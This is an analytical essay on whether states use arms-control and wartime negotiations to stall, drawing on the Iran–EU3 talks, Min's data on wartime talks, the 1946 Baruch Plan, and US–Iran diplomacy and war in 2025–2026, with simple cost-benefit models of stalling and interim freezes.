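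Rouhani blamed Washington for blocking a settlement. In the 2004 speech he said that Iran could have reached an accord with France and Germany if the United States and Britain had not interfered. In 2013 he said much the same about 2005, claiming that the French and Germans had agreed to a deal that Britain, under American pressure, could not accept. But he also told the council in 2004 that Europe was as determined as the United States to keep Iran from having the fuel cycle. His claims about a blocked settlement and about Europe's determination cannot both be entirely true. The claim about Europe's determination matches what Straw wrote in his preface, that Iran should get its fuel from abroad.

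So American participation in the talks would not have been enough by itself. A settlement also required the United States to tolerate some enrichment, and Britain would then probably have had less reason to hold out. Rice's position makes such a change look unlikely in 2005. A deal remained possible in principle, but American refusal removed the most valuable inducements and left the Europeans with too little to offer in return for what they asked of Iran.

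Jenkins thinks the Europeans missed a simpler solution in October 2003. They could have tied the suspension to the IAEA's investigation, so that Iran could resume enrichment once inspectors had confirmed that it had declared everything. That would have given Iran a reason to cooperate quickly and given the suspension a definite end. It would also have been risky for Europe, because inspectors might have cleared Iran without finding a hidden plant. As it was, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol after the referral, Jenkins told Fair Observer, and inspectors lost the wider access they had gained through the talks.

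### How much time Iran gained

The talks kept Iran's case out of the Security Council for about 27 months, from November 2003, when the Europeans blocked the American proposal to refer it, to February 2006. In the autumn of 2004 Rouhani hoped to delay a referral by another year, and Iran got about fifteen months.

The value of that delay depends on what the Security Council would have done in 2003. Iran ignored the Council's later order to stop enriching, so an earlier order might have had no more effect. But Rouhani feared a referral in 2003 partly because the United States had just overthrown the Iraqi government and seemed ready to use sanctions or force again. By late 2005 American forces were in serious trouble in Iraq and oil prices were high, which MERIP thought had reduced the appetite for confrontation. The talks delayed a referral through the months when Iran felt most exposed,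 although nobody has shown that the United States would otherwise have attacked.

At Isfahan, Iran had about thirteen months to finish and test the plant before the Paris Agreement stopped work there. Jenkins says the plant was due to start during 2004 anyway, so the talks protected the work from whatever pressure a referral might have brought, rather than speeding it up. Iran then lost almost nine months of production, between mid-November 2004 and 8 August 2005, but recovered quickly. Kane cites an IAEA report that by late April 2006 Iran had produced 110 tons of uranium hexafluoride since the previous September, enough for about ten weapons if Iran had been able to enrich it.

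Between October 2003 and January 2006, Iran was free to make centrifuges for only eight or nine months. These fell in two periods, from the Tehran statement to the Brussels understanding and from the summer of 2004 to the Paris Agreement. By Rouhani's 2004 count, Iran added about 350 centrifuges in the first year. Without talks, it could have built them the whole time.

The suspension delayed enrichment more than any other part of Iran's nuclear programme. The pilot plant at Natanz was nearly complete in February 2003, and Iran already had a tonne of gas to feed it. After restarting enrichment in February 2006, Iran announced on 11 April that it had enriched uranium to 3.5%, much as Rouhani had predicted. If its engineers had kept working in 2003, they could plausibly have reached that level in 2004 or early 2005, so the suspension probably delayed them by one to two years. This estimate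 assumes that nobody would have bombed Natanz or cut off its supplies.

Iran thus gained about a year of protected work on conversion but lost at least as long on enrichment, which was harder and mattered more to the Europeans. Rouhani's speech shows that Iran's negotiators valued the delay for its own sake, but they also seem to have been willing to settle on terms they offered.

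## How common is stalling, and did the Soviet Union do it over the atomic bomb?

People who warn that a state may negotiate to gain time usually point to North Korea and Iran. These cases are famous largely because both programmes kept growing, so they provide little evidence of how often states stall.

A made-up example shows how large the error could be. Suppose states that were behind entered 100 negotiations and stalled in 20 of them, and half of those stalls worked. Suppose people remember all ten successful stalls, but only one of the ten failed stalls and eight of the 80 sincere negotiations. Anyone who studied the 19 remembered cases would find 11 stalls and conclude that states stall 58% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

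Observers can also make the opposite error. A government that stalls skilfully and keeps quiet about it will look like one that negotiated sincerely but failed to reach agreement, and few negotiators publish a speech like Rouhani's.

The history also depends on who writes it. *Words of War* describes how American officials who had negotiated with Communists in Korea and Vietnam later wrote books about the other side's cynicism and time-wasting. Admiral C. Turner Joy, who led the delegation in Korea, called his *How Communists Negotiate*. Min objects to the assumption in such books that the Americans were much more sincere, and gives an example of American stalling in peacetime. In the early 1970s, several NATO governments wanted to shrink their armies. To prevent this, the United States proposed negotiating joint reductions with the Soviet bloc. Washington and Moscow both encouraged the talks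 while intending them to languish, and NATO countries largely maintained their military spending.

The best way around the problem is to count every negotiation of a certain kind, whether or not anyone remembers it.

### Two centuries of wartime talks

*Talking While Fighting* (Min, 2020) did this for states at war, using new data that record day by day whether the two sides were negotiating. The version in *Words of War* covers 92 wars between 1823 and 2003 and 189 periods of talks. It also draws on a record of more than 1,700 battles, according to *Negotiation as a tool of war* (McInerny, 2025), a report on a lecture Min gave at UCLA.

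The talks ended the war in 52 cases and failed in 137, or 143 by the count in a later chapter. Nobody can observe intentions across 92 wars, so the data do not label any talks as insincere. Min instead looks for patterns we would expect if some governments were only pretending to want peace.

| | Wars before 1945 | Wars after 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Days of war with talks under way | 11% | 28% |
| Periods of talks | 116 | 73 |
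| Talks that outsiders brought about | 27 (23%) | 49 (67%) |
| Effect of one-sided fighting on the chance that talks start | 15% higher | No clear effect |
| Effect of one-sided fighting on the chance that talks end the war | 27% higher | About 120% higher |

The last two rows give the effect of a one-point rise in Min's index, which measures how far the previous sixty days of battle had favoured one side. The 120% figure is very uncertain, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to over 300%.

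Before 1945, governments at war mostly talked when one side was clearly winning, and they arranged the talks themselves. After 1945, the United Nations and other outsiders pushed them into talks much more often, whatever was happening on the battlefield. Compared with a day without talks, a war was nearly twelve times as likely to end on a day when the two sides were holding talks they had arranged themselves, but not quite three times as likely when outsiders had brought the talks about. This fits Min's theory that outside pressure makes insincere talks more likely.

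Mediators might choose the hardest wars, and their talks would then fail even if everyone was sincere. Min tested this with a separate record of 151 outside attempts to make peace between 1945 and 1999. Half of the attempts came in the first third of a war, before anyone could know that it would be hard to end, and outsiders were no more likely to step in when the stakes were higher. This makes the objection less convincing, although mediators may have seen signs of difficulty that are not in the data.

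On these figures, at most about three-quarters of the talks can have been insincere, because talks that ended a war were sincere by Min's definition. The real share must be lower, since Min accepts that a fair number of the failed talks were honest attempts. Stalling must be rarer still, because Min also counts talks as insincere if a government held them to shift blame or win sympathy and had no particular use for the time. The data cannot show how far below three-quarters the share of stalling lies.

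### Do failed talks help the side that needs time?

Min also compared the sixty days of fighting before each failed negotiation with the sixty days after it. *Words of War* reports that the fighting tended to shift in favour of the state that had been attacked. The attacker chooses when to start a war and is usually better prepared, so the defender has more to gain from a pause in which to mobilise. The effect came largely from the first failed talks in each war. Min found no such shift around imaginary talks placed at random dates.

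A shift of this kind does not show that anyone was stalling, because sincere talks also give an unprepared army time to prepare. The talks may not even have caused the shift. Governments choose when to open talks, and one that expects reinforcements in three weeks has a good reason to start now. In that case, the reinforcements would have turned the battle even without the talks.

Min's best example of a successful stall has this problem. In April 1849 a French army of seven or eight thousand men tried and failed to take Rome from the republicans who had driven out the pope. On 8 May Louis Napoleon, the French president, sent the diplomat Ferdinand Lesseps to negotiate a ceasefire. The same day he wrote to the army's commander, General Oudinot, promising reinforcements. Lesseps arranged a two-week armistice and persuaded the Romans to let French troops occupy hills outside the city, supposedly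 for the soldiers' health. On 31 May he signed a treaty of alliance with the Romans. Oudinot refused to sign it, handed Lesseps an order to return to France, and began a siege three days later with about 20,000 men. Rome surrendered at the start of July.

Min grants that France would have won anyway, and that the reinforcements would have arrived without any talks. But the talks made victory easier by giving the French the hills without a fight, and they quietened opposition at home during an election. Lesseps knew nothing of the plan, so however closely the Romans watched him, they would have found him sincere. A negotiator's good faith is therefore weak evidence of his government's.

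Other stalls achieve nothing. When Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, Greece dragged out the ceasefire talks to win sympathy abroad and prepare for more fighting, but Turkish forces resumed their advance two weeks later.

### What carries over to weapons programmes

In a war, both sides learn something from each battle about who is likely to win, but a weapons programme produces far less public evidence. Until a government tests a weapon or admits inspectors, it can go on believing, or pretending, that it will soon be in a much better position. If Min is right that such uncertainty encourages insincere talks, then insincere talks about secret programmes should be fairly common.

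But these figures are hard to apply to nuclear programmes. Outsiders prompted 59% of the talks in wars between minor powers, but only 20% in wars that involved a major power. Any dispute with the United States belongs in the second group, where governments mostly talk because they choose to. Min's sixty-day comparison is also far too short for a programme that needs years to build a reactor.

Min's evidence on nuclear talks consists of individual examples. Min suggests that in 2021, during talks to revive the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran that Donald Trump had abandoned, Iran's supreme leader may have delayed over the summer so that a new hard-line president could take office in August and bargain from a stronger position. Another example is the two summits between Trump and Kim Jong Un, where both leaders seem to have cared more about being seen to talk than about making progress. These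 examples are plausible, but they have the selection problem that the count of wars avoided.

### The American plan of June 1946

The Soviet Union is a useful third case because it was a great power and was trying to catch up with the only state that had the bomb. In December 1945, four months after Hiroshima, Stalin agreed to set up a United Nations commission on the control of atomic energy. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) reconstruct what followed, looking for lessons for newer technologies such as AI.

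The American proposal began as a March 1946 report by a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. The committee argued that inspectors could not prevent cheating if countries ran their own atomic plants, so an international authority should own all the world's uranium and do all the dangerous work. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages once the authority existed. Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the first bombs were designed, describes the report as relying more on openness and cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union than on immediate punishment.

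Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it much tougher. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission's members that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Under Baruch's version, any country that broke the rules would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. His plan would also begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources.

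This order of events favoured the United States. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal some of its most closely guarded secrets at the start, while the Americans gave up almost nothing until later. If Washington then withdrew, it would still have its bombs and would know where the Soviet mines were. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", which makes Baruch's objection to the Soviet veto look rather one-sided.

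### Gromyko's answer and the vote

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would promise never to make or use atomic weapons, and the United States would destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would see that countries kept the agreement. The Security Council would oversee both, with the veto intact. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, so in practice Stalin's government would have been responsible for punishing any Soviet violations.

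Both plans faced the commitment problem. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed while the Soviet Union kept its laboratories and could have continued its programme in secret. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have stopped its programme while the United States still had bombs, and even after those bombs were gone, American engineers would have been the only ones who had built one.

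The commission voted on the American plan at the end of December. Ten members supported it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Since the plan could not work without Moscow, everyone understood the Soviet abstention as a veto. The Soviet Union could expect to lose by a similar margin in any international authority that decided by majority, which helps to explain why it would not give up its real veto.

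### The Soviet programme during the talks

| Date | The talks | The Soviet programme | American bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | Not yet begun | Stalin orders an all-out effort after Hiroshima | Two dropped on Japan |
| June–July 1946 | Baruch and Gromyko present their plans | No working reactor | Two exploded in tests at Bikini Atoll |
| December 1946 | The commission votes | A small experimental reactor starts up in Moscow | Fewer than 20 in 1947 |
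| June 1948 | The commission has reported a deadlock | The first reactor built to make plutonium for bombs starts up in the Urals | Stockpile growing |
| August 1949 | No agreement in sight | First test of a bomb | More than 100 |

Zaidi and Dafoe write that the American and Soviet programmes both "continued unhindered" during the talks, and the Americans carried out the Bikini tests within six weeks of Baruch's speech. The Soviet Union promised no freeze and admitted no inspectors. In this respect it did better than Iran, which had to leave its centrifuges idle to keep the Europeans talking.

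The Soviet reactor in Moscow first ran on 25 December 1946, a few days before the vote. The reactor was an experiment, and the Soviet Union was still more than two and a half years from a bomb, so the timing does not show that the diplomats had held the Americans off until the physicists were ready. If the Soviet government had needed the talks to protect its programme, it would have needed them even more in 1947 and 1948, while it was building the plutonium plant.

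### Was Moscow playing for time?

The best argument that the Soviet Union was playing for time is that the talks continued after the vote. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the haggling went on until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the United Nations dissolved the commission only in 1952. On this view, the Soviet Union negotiated for three years without conceding anything while it built its bomb.

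Soviet conduct in 1946 does not fit this view well. A state that needs talks to continue has to give the other side some hope. Gromyko could have accepted international ownership in principle and then spent two years arguing about which mines it covered. Instead, within five days he proposed a plan that the Americans were certain to refuse, and he gave them little reason to think that patience would be rewarded.

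According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians believe that the Soviet government did not expect anyone to accept Gromyko's plan. It wanted to embarrass the United States by calling for a ban on a weapon only the Americans had, and to learn about their programme. It probably learned little from the talks beyond what its spies had already supplied, since the first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design they had stolen.

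The Soviet Union was probably negotiating insincerely, but mainly for propaganda and information. Any time it gained seems to have been incidental. This judgement is tentative because historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, and Zaidi and Dafoe rely mostly on work about the United States. It would change if a document showed that Stalin had told Gromyko to prolong the talks until the plutonium was ready.

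The Soviet Union also had a reason other than delay to refuse the American terms. Baruch's plan would have stopped its programme and left it permanently dependent on an authority that its rivals controlled. Even a government that sincerely wanted international control might have refused it.

It is harder to say whether Stalin would have accepted a fairer plan. In December 1945 the Americans had shown him a softer one, in which the two sides could begin a new stage before completing the last. By June they had hardened their position, after the discovery of a Soviet spy ring and a dispute over Soviet troops in Iran. They never formally offered him the Acheson–Lilienthal version. However, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb before any of these plans existed, and any version would have required him to stop. He probably would have refused, although a cautious government might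 also have pursued a bomb while waiting to see what the talks would offer.

The Americans were hardly more sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating only for propaganda. They also mention a minority view that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda from the start. A foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Subcommittee's *The Baruch Plan*, which Congress published as the United States prepared for new arms talks with Moscow, calls the plan "an early, serious attempt" at international control. That description fits the Acheson–Lilienthal report, whose drafters seem to have believed it could work.

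Delay suited Washington reasonably well, since each month without an agreement was another month it alone had the bomb. In September 1944, two of the government's leading scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet test came about four years after the first American one, yet it surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. Both governments expected to do well without a deal, so neither had much reason to make the concessions a deal would have required.

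### Would the bomb have come later without the talks?

The Soviet Union probably did not stall over the atomic bomb. The speed of its programme depended on how fast its engineers could find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium, and the talks did not affect any of these. The talks could have brought the bomb forward only if the United States would otherwise have acted to stop it.

The United States was not preparing an attack that the talks could have postponed, although delaying one would have been the most obvious reason to stall. It had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and badly misjudged how far the Soviet programme had got, so it would have struggled to destroy that programme. Trade sanctions would have had little effect because the Soviet Union traded little with the West and already treated the bomb as its highest priority.

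If the Soviet Union had accepted Baruch's plan and kept to it, there would have been no test in 1949. But Stalin could have kept his programme just the same by refusing to attend the talks. People who accuse a government of stalling often confuse the effect of refusing an agreement with the effect of holding talks. They may credit the talks with time that the government gained by refusing the deal.

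## What happens when the stronger side decides that talks are a stall?

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, two days after American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva about Iran's nuclear programme. American officials told reporters that day that there had been "no seriousness to achieve a real deal", according to Davenport (2026) in *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*. Iranian officials concluded that Washington was not serious either, as it had now twice joined an attack on their country during negotiations.

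### From talks to war

In April 2025 President Trump gave Iran 60 days to agree to a deal. Talks began on 12 April, with Oman mediating between Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, and Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy. Witkoff said beforehand that he was open to compromise and that Washington's red line was an Iranian nuclear weapon, according to The Iran Primer. The two sides last met on 23 May and planned a sixth round for Sunday 15 June, Egypt Independent reported. Israel attacked Iran on Friday 13 June, and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites eight days later.

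Talks resumed in Oman in early February 2026 and continued in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. After the third round, Oman's foreign minister spoke of "substantial progress", and the two sides agreed to technical talks on 2 March. On 28 February, two days before those talks were due, American and Israeli forces attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. They bombed Iran for 38 days before a ceasefire in early April, according to *With Trump in a holding pattern on Iran war* (Madhani and Lee, 2026). Iran largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil.

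When talks in Pakistan failed on 13 April, Trump ordered a naval blockade of Iranian ports. Iran International reports that he lifted it on 18 June, under an interim agreement, and reimposed it on 14 July. The agreement, a memorandum of understanding, gave the two governments 60 days to settle the nuclear programme and sanctions, but it broke down within three weeks. Gulf News' *Trump's 60-day Iran deadline expires. The war goes on* reports that Iran read the agreement as giving it authority over shipping in the strait and attacked vessels that used channels outside Iranian waters. The United States responded by bombing southern Iran, and on 8 July Trump declared the agreement "over", according to Aaj News' *Trump's Iran endgame slips further out of reach* (2026).

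The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a deal. On 1 December Trump said the United States no longer needed one, according to *Trump says US no longer seeking agreement with Iran* (杨, 2026). Four days later Araghchi said diplomacy was still possible if Washington was serious, and called the June memorandum an "available basis" for talks, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

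### Iran's offer and Witkoff's objections

In *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (2026), Kelsey Davenport, who directs nonproliferation policy at the Arms Control Association, reconstructs Iran's offer of 26 February from the accounts of officials who knew its contents. By her account, Iran would stop enriching uranium for several years, then enrich to at most 20%, in up to 30 cascades (linked groups) of its advanced IR-6 centrifuges, to fuel research reactors that it planned to build over ten years. It would not accumulate enriched uranium gas, and it would accept broad IAEA oversight. Araghchi later said that Iran had also offered to dilute its stock of 60% uranium.

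The United States wanted Iran to give up enrichment, dismantle its nuclear plants and send its enriched uranium gas abroad. Witkoff told reporters on 3 March why he thought Iran had not been serious, and Davenport used recordings and transcripts to respond to him.

| What Witkoff held against Iran | Davenport's reply |
|---|---|
| It kept seven or eight years' fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor, which he took for a hidden stockpile | The IAEA had tracked and published this 45.5 kg of fuel. It was too little for a bomb, and Iran would first have had to turn it back into gas, at a kind of plant that Israel had destroyed |
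| It based its 20% limit on that reactor's needs, and the limit would bring it two months closer to a bomb | The time to a bomb also depends on the number of centrifuges and the stock of uranium, and Iran had offered not to build up a stock |
| It refused free reactor fuel for life, so it must only have wanted to enrich | Iran had long rejected any deal without enrichment, and had little reason to rely on a government that left the 2015 nuclear deal |
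| It had been testing for a weapon since 2003 | American intelligence and the IAEA both dated the end of the organised weapons programme to 2003, and the IAEA found no credible evidence of weapons work after 2009 |
| It made no effort to discuss its missiles | Witkoff had agreed to leave missiles to separate regional talks, so he should not have expected Iran to raise them in Geneva |

Davenport is most convincing about the reactor, where Witkoff got checkable facts wrong, and less convincing about missiles. In The Times of Israel's *Iranians 'twisted themselves into pretzels' on enrichment*, an American official complained that Iran never tried to convene its neighbours for the separate missile talks, which he called "one of the first tells". Davenport grants that this may be true. It suggests that Iran didn't want to discuss its missiles, but a state can avoid that subject and still want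 a nuclear deal.

### The case for suspicion

Witkoff could have been right about Iran even though he argued badly. In June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. By the IAEA's measure, that is enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. After the June strikes, Iran shut inspectors out of the bombed sites, in breach of its inspection agreement. Witkoff exaggerated when he said the IAEA could not inspect anything in Iran, since it still visited the Tehran reactor, but it could not visit the sites that mattered most.

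The offer also left Iran with a lot, because enriching uranium to 20% is most of the work of reaching weapons grade. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in March that 20% "is a lot of enrichment", and that the negotiations had been based on "zero or something very, very limited". Davenport agrees that the offer was not restrictive enough to block a bomb effectively, thinks the reactor plan was too ambitious, and reports that nobody in Geneva discussed verification in detail.

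These are good reasons to reject the offer, but they do not show that Iran wanted delay. To judge whether it was stalling, we would need to know what it could do with more time. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate on 18 March that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since June. If that is right, Iran's power was growing slowly, and the situation does not seem to have met the usual condition for a preventive attack, which is a coming shift in power too large to bargain away.

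Iran may have been using the time for construction instead. It had a deeply buried site near Natanz, Pickaxe Mountain, which it said was for assembling centrifuges. Davenport (2026) writes in *Trump Seeks Deal With Iran to End War* that Iran was also burying a chamber at another site, possibly for testing high explosives. Without inspectors, the United States had to rely on intelligence to judge how much such work mattered.

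The distance between the two positions explains the slow progress about as well as stalling does. Washington would accept only zero enrichment, and Iran refused it. The same issue had divided Iran from the Europeans in 2005. Marcus Schneider, an analyst in Beirut, told DW in *Why did diplomacy fail between the US and Iran?* (2026) that he thought the talks could never have succeeded for this reason. Davenport regards the offer as an opening bid that Iran would probably have improved, and Grossi said that "maybe" a deal was possible, but the attack came before this could be tested.

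### Did the United States use the talks as cover?

Many Iranians suspect that Washington was the one playing for time, while it prepared to attack. There is fairly strong evidence of deception in June 2025, at least by Israel. A Wall Street Journal report in To Vima called the talks "the perfect cover" for Israel's attack. An Israeli official said Israel had announced a trip by two senior officials to see Witkoff so that Tehran would think Israel was still debating a strike with the White House, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump 'played the game together with Israel'*.

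Israel Hayom (2025), relaying The Washington Post, reported that Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, helped to mask the coming strike as the 60-day deadline passed. But it also quoted a source who said they had planned the attack in case the talks failed. Doran, in *The Ultimate Deception*, argued instead that the two leaders "simply said what they meant". Trump had announced a deadline and warned of force, but he could still have hidden the date of the strike.

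In 2026 the United States prepared to attack Iran while negotiating with it. Axios' *Two months, two tracks* (2026) reports that Trump almost ordered strikes on 14 January. He then sent large forces to the region and secretly planned a joint operation with Israel, while exploring whether the threat could get him a deal. After the second round of talks, military planners prepared to strike on 21 February, but bad weather and the need for better coordination delayed the operation, according to European Pravda's *Media reveals what delayed US and Israeli operation against Iran* (2026). European Pravda's *Axios learns of Trump-Netanyahu call after which they decided to attack Iran* (2026) reports that Netanyahu told Trump in a call on 23 February that Khamenei and his top advisers would meet in one place that Saturday, and they decided to attack then. The third round of talks took place between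 that call and the attack.

Officials disagree about what the third round was for. In Axios' *U.S. and Israel delayed original Iran strike by a week, officials say* (2026), one Israeli official says the round was meant to pass the time and keep the Iranians believing in diplomacy. A second says the talks were genuine and Trump could have postponed the strike again if he had seen serious progress. Two American officials also denied that the round was a ruse. American officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in March that the decision to strike came at the last minute, but two Israeli sources told The Jerusalem Post that the date was set well in advance.

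These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a government can set a date and still be willing to cancel. The witnesses also have different interests. American officials do not want to admit to negotiating in bad faith, while an Israeli official may enjoy taking credit for a clever deception, much as Rouhani did in 2004.

It seems most likely that Trump had mixed motives. He would probably have taken a deal in which Iran gave up enrichment, but he had little reason to expect one, and the weeks of talks gave him time to move ships and aircraft into place. He moved them openly, and American officials say they warned the Iranians what the deployment was for. Short talks don't prove that the stronger side is sincere, because a state that wants cover for an attack needs only a few weeks, while a state that is behind and has a plant to build may need years.

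### Why Iran became harder to settle with

A weaker state that expects to be attacked even if it signs a deal has less reason to sign. Suppose a deal is worth 100 to the weaker state if the stronger one keeps to it, and nothing if the stronger one takes the concessions and attacks anyway. Holding out is worth 40. The weaker state should accept if it thinks the stronger one is more than 40% likely to keep its word. If an attack during talks cuts that estimate from 60% to 30%, the weaker state will refuse the same offer, and the deal would have to be worth more than 133 for it to accept. The stronger state will see the same behaviour it would expect from a state that was stalling, even though the weaker state is negotiating sincerely and refuses out of distrust.

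Iran's behaviour since February broadly fits this. Within four weeks of the attack it asked for reparations, the closure of American bases in the Gulf and the right to charge ships for using the strait, none of which it had sought before the war. Its chief negotiator said in the spring that Iran had "no trust in guarantees or words", only in actions, according to FOX 9's *Nuclear issues remain unresolved as Trump weighs peace deal*. In November Araghchi still wanted guarantees that Washington was serious before going any further, according to Reuters' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026).

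In WNYC's *What will Trump do next with Iran?*, Vali Nasr, a scholar of Iranian politics, says Iran's leaders believe Trump's military threats but regard his offers to talk as a way to buy time. In MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026), Alan Eyre, a former American negotiator, says Iran's leaders believe that "if they soften their position, they are dead". The strikes killed some of the people who might have argued for a settlement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that they included Ali Larijani, Iran's top national security official, and Kamal Kharazi, a former foreign minister. The Trump administration had hoped to negotiate with both.

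Distrust is not the only explanation. Davenport suggests that Iran's new leaders asked for more because control of the strait gave them leverage, and Iran already had a grievance from 2018, when Trump abandoned the nuclear deal even though Iran was complying. Some agreements were also still possible despite the distrust. Spetalnick (2026) pointed out in *What challenges could stand in the way of a final US-Iran deal?* that the June memorandum gave Iran immediate relief from the blockade and postponed enrichment and the other hardest issues. In September the two sides explored another exchange, in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift the blockade. Either side can reverse such an exchange within days, so it requires much less trust than shipping enriched uranium abroad.

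### Waiting for the midterms

In August 2026 Robert Harward, a retired American vice admiral, said that Iran was playing for time, according to Raufoglu's *Former CENTCOM Deputy Robert Harward*. Senior Iranian officials said much the same in October, telling Reuters that Iran had prolonged the talks to weaken Trump before the congressional elections of 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Iran prolongs talks in stalemate to influence US midterms, officials say* (2026). American voters were angry about petrol prices, and Iran did not want to make concessions that would help Trump.

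These officials described a way to gain political time, which a state does by waiting for an event, such as an election, that may weaken the other side's leaders. A state gains time for its programme when its engineers can work undisturbed, as Iran's did at Isfahan in 2004. The officials in 2026 talked about the election and the bombing they expected afterwards, not about centrifuges. A state can gain political time even while its programme stands still, so a freeze on enrichment would not have removed Iran's reason to wait for the vote. A state with secret sites may gain both kinds of time at once.

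The officials' account deserves some of the same caution as Rouhani's speech. Iran's annual inflation had reached 73.6%, its currency had lost nearly 35% against the dollar since July, and its seaborne crude exports had fallen to zero. Officials in that position have a reason to present a deadlock as a strategy. The officials also gave distrust and fear of another attack as reasons for delay. Iran had also offered to reopen the strait within seven days, under its own control, if the United States ended the blockade and the fighting, eased restrictions on Iranian oil and released frozen assets. Trump rejected this offer in September, according to Naharnet's *Officials say mediators still working with Iran and US on possible deal* (2026). Iran was willing to settle shipping first, but not to begin with its nuclear programme, as Washington wanted.

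The Republicans did suffer setbacks in the elections. Nakhoul and Irish (2026) reported in *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Reuters, 17 November) that Iran's leaders were emboldened and demanded that Washington make the first move. Trump had decided that more bombing would not change the outcome and was relying on the blockade to force concessions. Each government acted as if time was on its side. The analyst Ali Vaez had described the same attitude in Sentinel Colorado, and added that both were also using the pause to prepare for more fighting. Their behaviour fits Yildiz's model of optimistic bargainers.

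Iran may have made a mistake by waiting. Dennis Ross, a former American negotiator, argued in September that both sides could have stronger reasons to settle before the vote, because Trump would face fewer constraints afterwards. On 1 December Trump said he was no longer looking for an agreement, which is some evidence that Ross was right, though Trump has changed his position on Iran before.

### The cost of each error

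A leader that suspects a stall can make two errors: trusting a staller, or attacking a laggard that is negotiating sincerely.

Suppose s is the chance that the laggard is stalling, q the chance that an attack would stop its programme, H the harm that a finished programme would do and W the cost of a war. If a sincere laggard would settle and comply, an attack is worth its cost only when

s × q × H > W

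With H at 100 and W at 30, a leader who is 80% sure the talks are a stall should attack if the attack has a 50% chance of working, because 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40, which is more than W. If the chance of success is only 30%, the result is 24, which is less than W, and the leader should keep talking even though the other side is probably stalling. So a leader needs to know both whether the other side is sincere and whether force would work.

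In Iran's case q looks low. After four weeks of bombing, Iran still had its enriched uranium, and neither attacker had struck Pickaxe Mountain. Grossi said that more than 200 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60% was probably stored at Isfahan, perhaps too deep underground to destroy. Khamenei's son had succeeded him, and the government remained in place. In August, *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) described the nuclear programme as still unresolved. The strikes of June 2025 had done more to stop enrichment, and Gabbard said they "obliterated" it, but they also led to inspectors losing access to the bombed sites.

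The war had killed thousands of people by April, according to The Citizen's *Trump, Iran cite progress in talks as uncertainty hangs over Strait*. It also drove up energy prices worldwide and used up important American weapons. An Iranian naval commander said in December that traffic through the strait had dropped from more than 3,600 ships a month to five or six a day. Supporters of the war can argue that it also damaged Iran's navy, missile forces and leadership, which the nuclear talks could not have done.

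Nobody can know what would have happened if the talks had continued. But on 28 February the technical talks were only two days away, and Trump could have waited for them without committing himself to trust Iran indefinitely. He said afterwards that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks, which Gabbard's testimony and Grossi's statements contradict. If Gabbard and Grossi were right, another month of talks would have added little nuclear risk, although the United States would have had to keep its forces in the region and might have missed the chance to kill Iran's leaders together. If Iran was secretly preparing to enrich its 60% uranium further, a month could have mattered a great deal, and Iran had barred the inspectors who might have ruled this out.

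Iran could make both errors too. If its leaders thought the February talks protected them, they trusted a government that was preparing to attack. Davenport thinks they may have misjudged how long Trump would negotiate, or Witkoff may never have made that clear to them. Now they risk mistaking a genuine American offer for another trick, and the blockade makes that error harmful as well.

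## How can the stronger side guard against stalling?

A leader doesn't have to be sure that a laggard is sincere before it agrees to talk. Let q now stand for the chance that the laggard is sincere, B for what a settlement would be worth to the leader, and E for the harm that stalled talks would do to it, with B and E both measured against refusing to talk. If sincere talks always succeed, talking pays when

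qB > (1 − q)E

If B is 10 and E is 5, q has to exceed one third. If the leader obtains an interim freeze that halts the laggard's programme during the talks, and E falls to 1, q only has to exceed one in eleven. The leader has learned nothing new about the laggard's intentions, but it can accept a higher risk that the laggard is stalling, because the freeze limits the harm that stalling would do.

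Sincere talks often fail, which raises these thresholds. If only half of them succeed, and the leader also loses E when they fail, q must exceed two thirds without a freeze and two elevenths with one. The leader usually has to offer something in return for the freeze as well, such as easing some sanctions. If a staller could keep that relief and the leader lost another 1 as a result, E would be 2, and the original threshold with a freeze would rise from one eleventh to one sixth.

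### What the laggard's answer reveals

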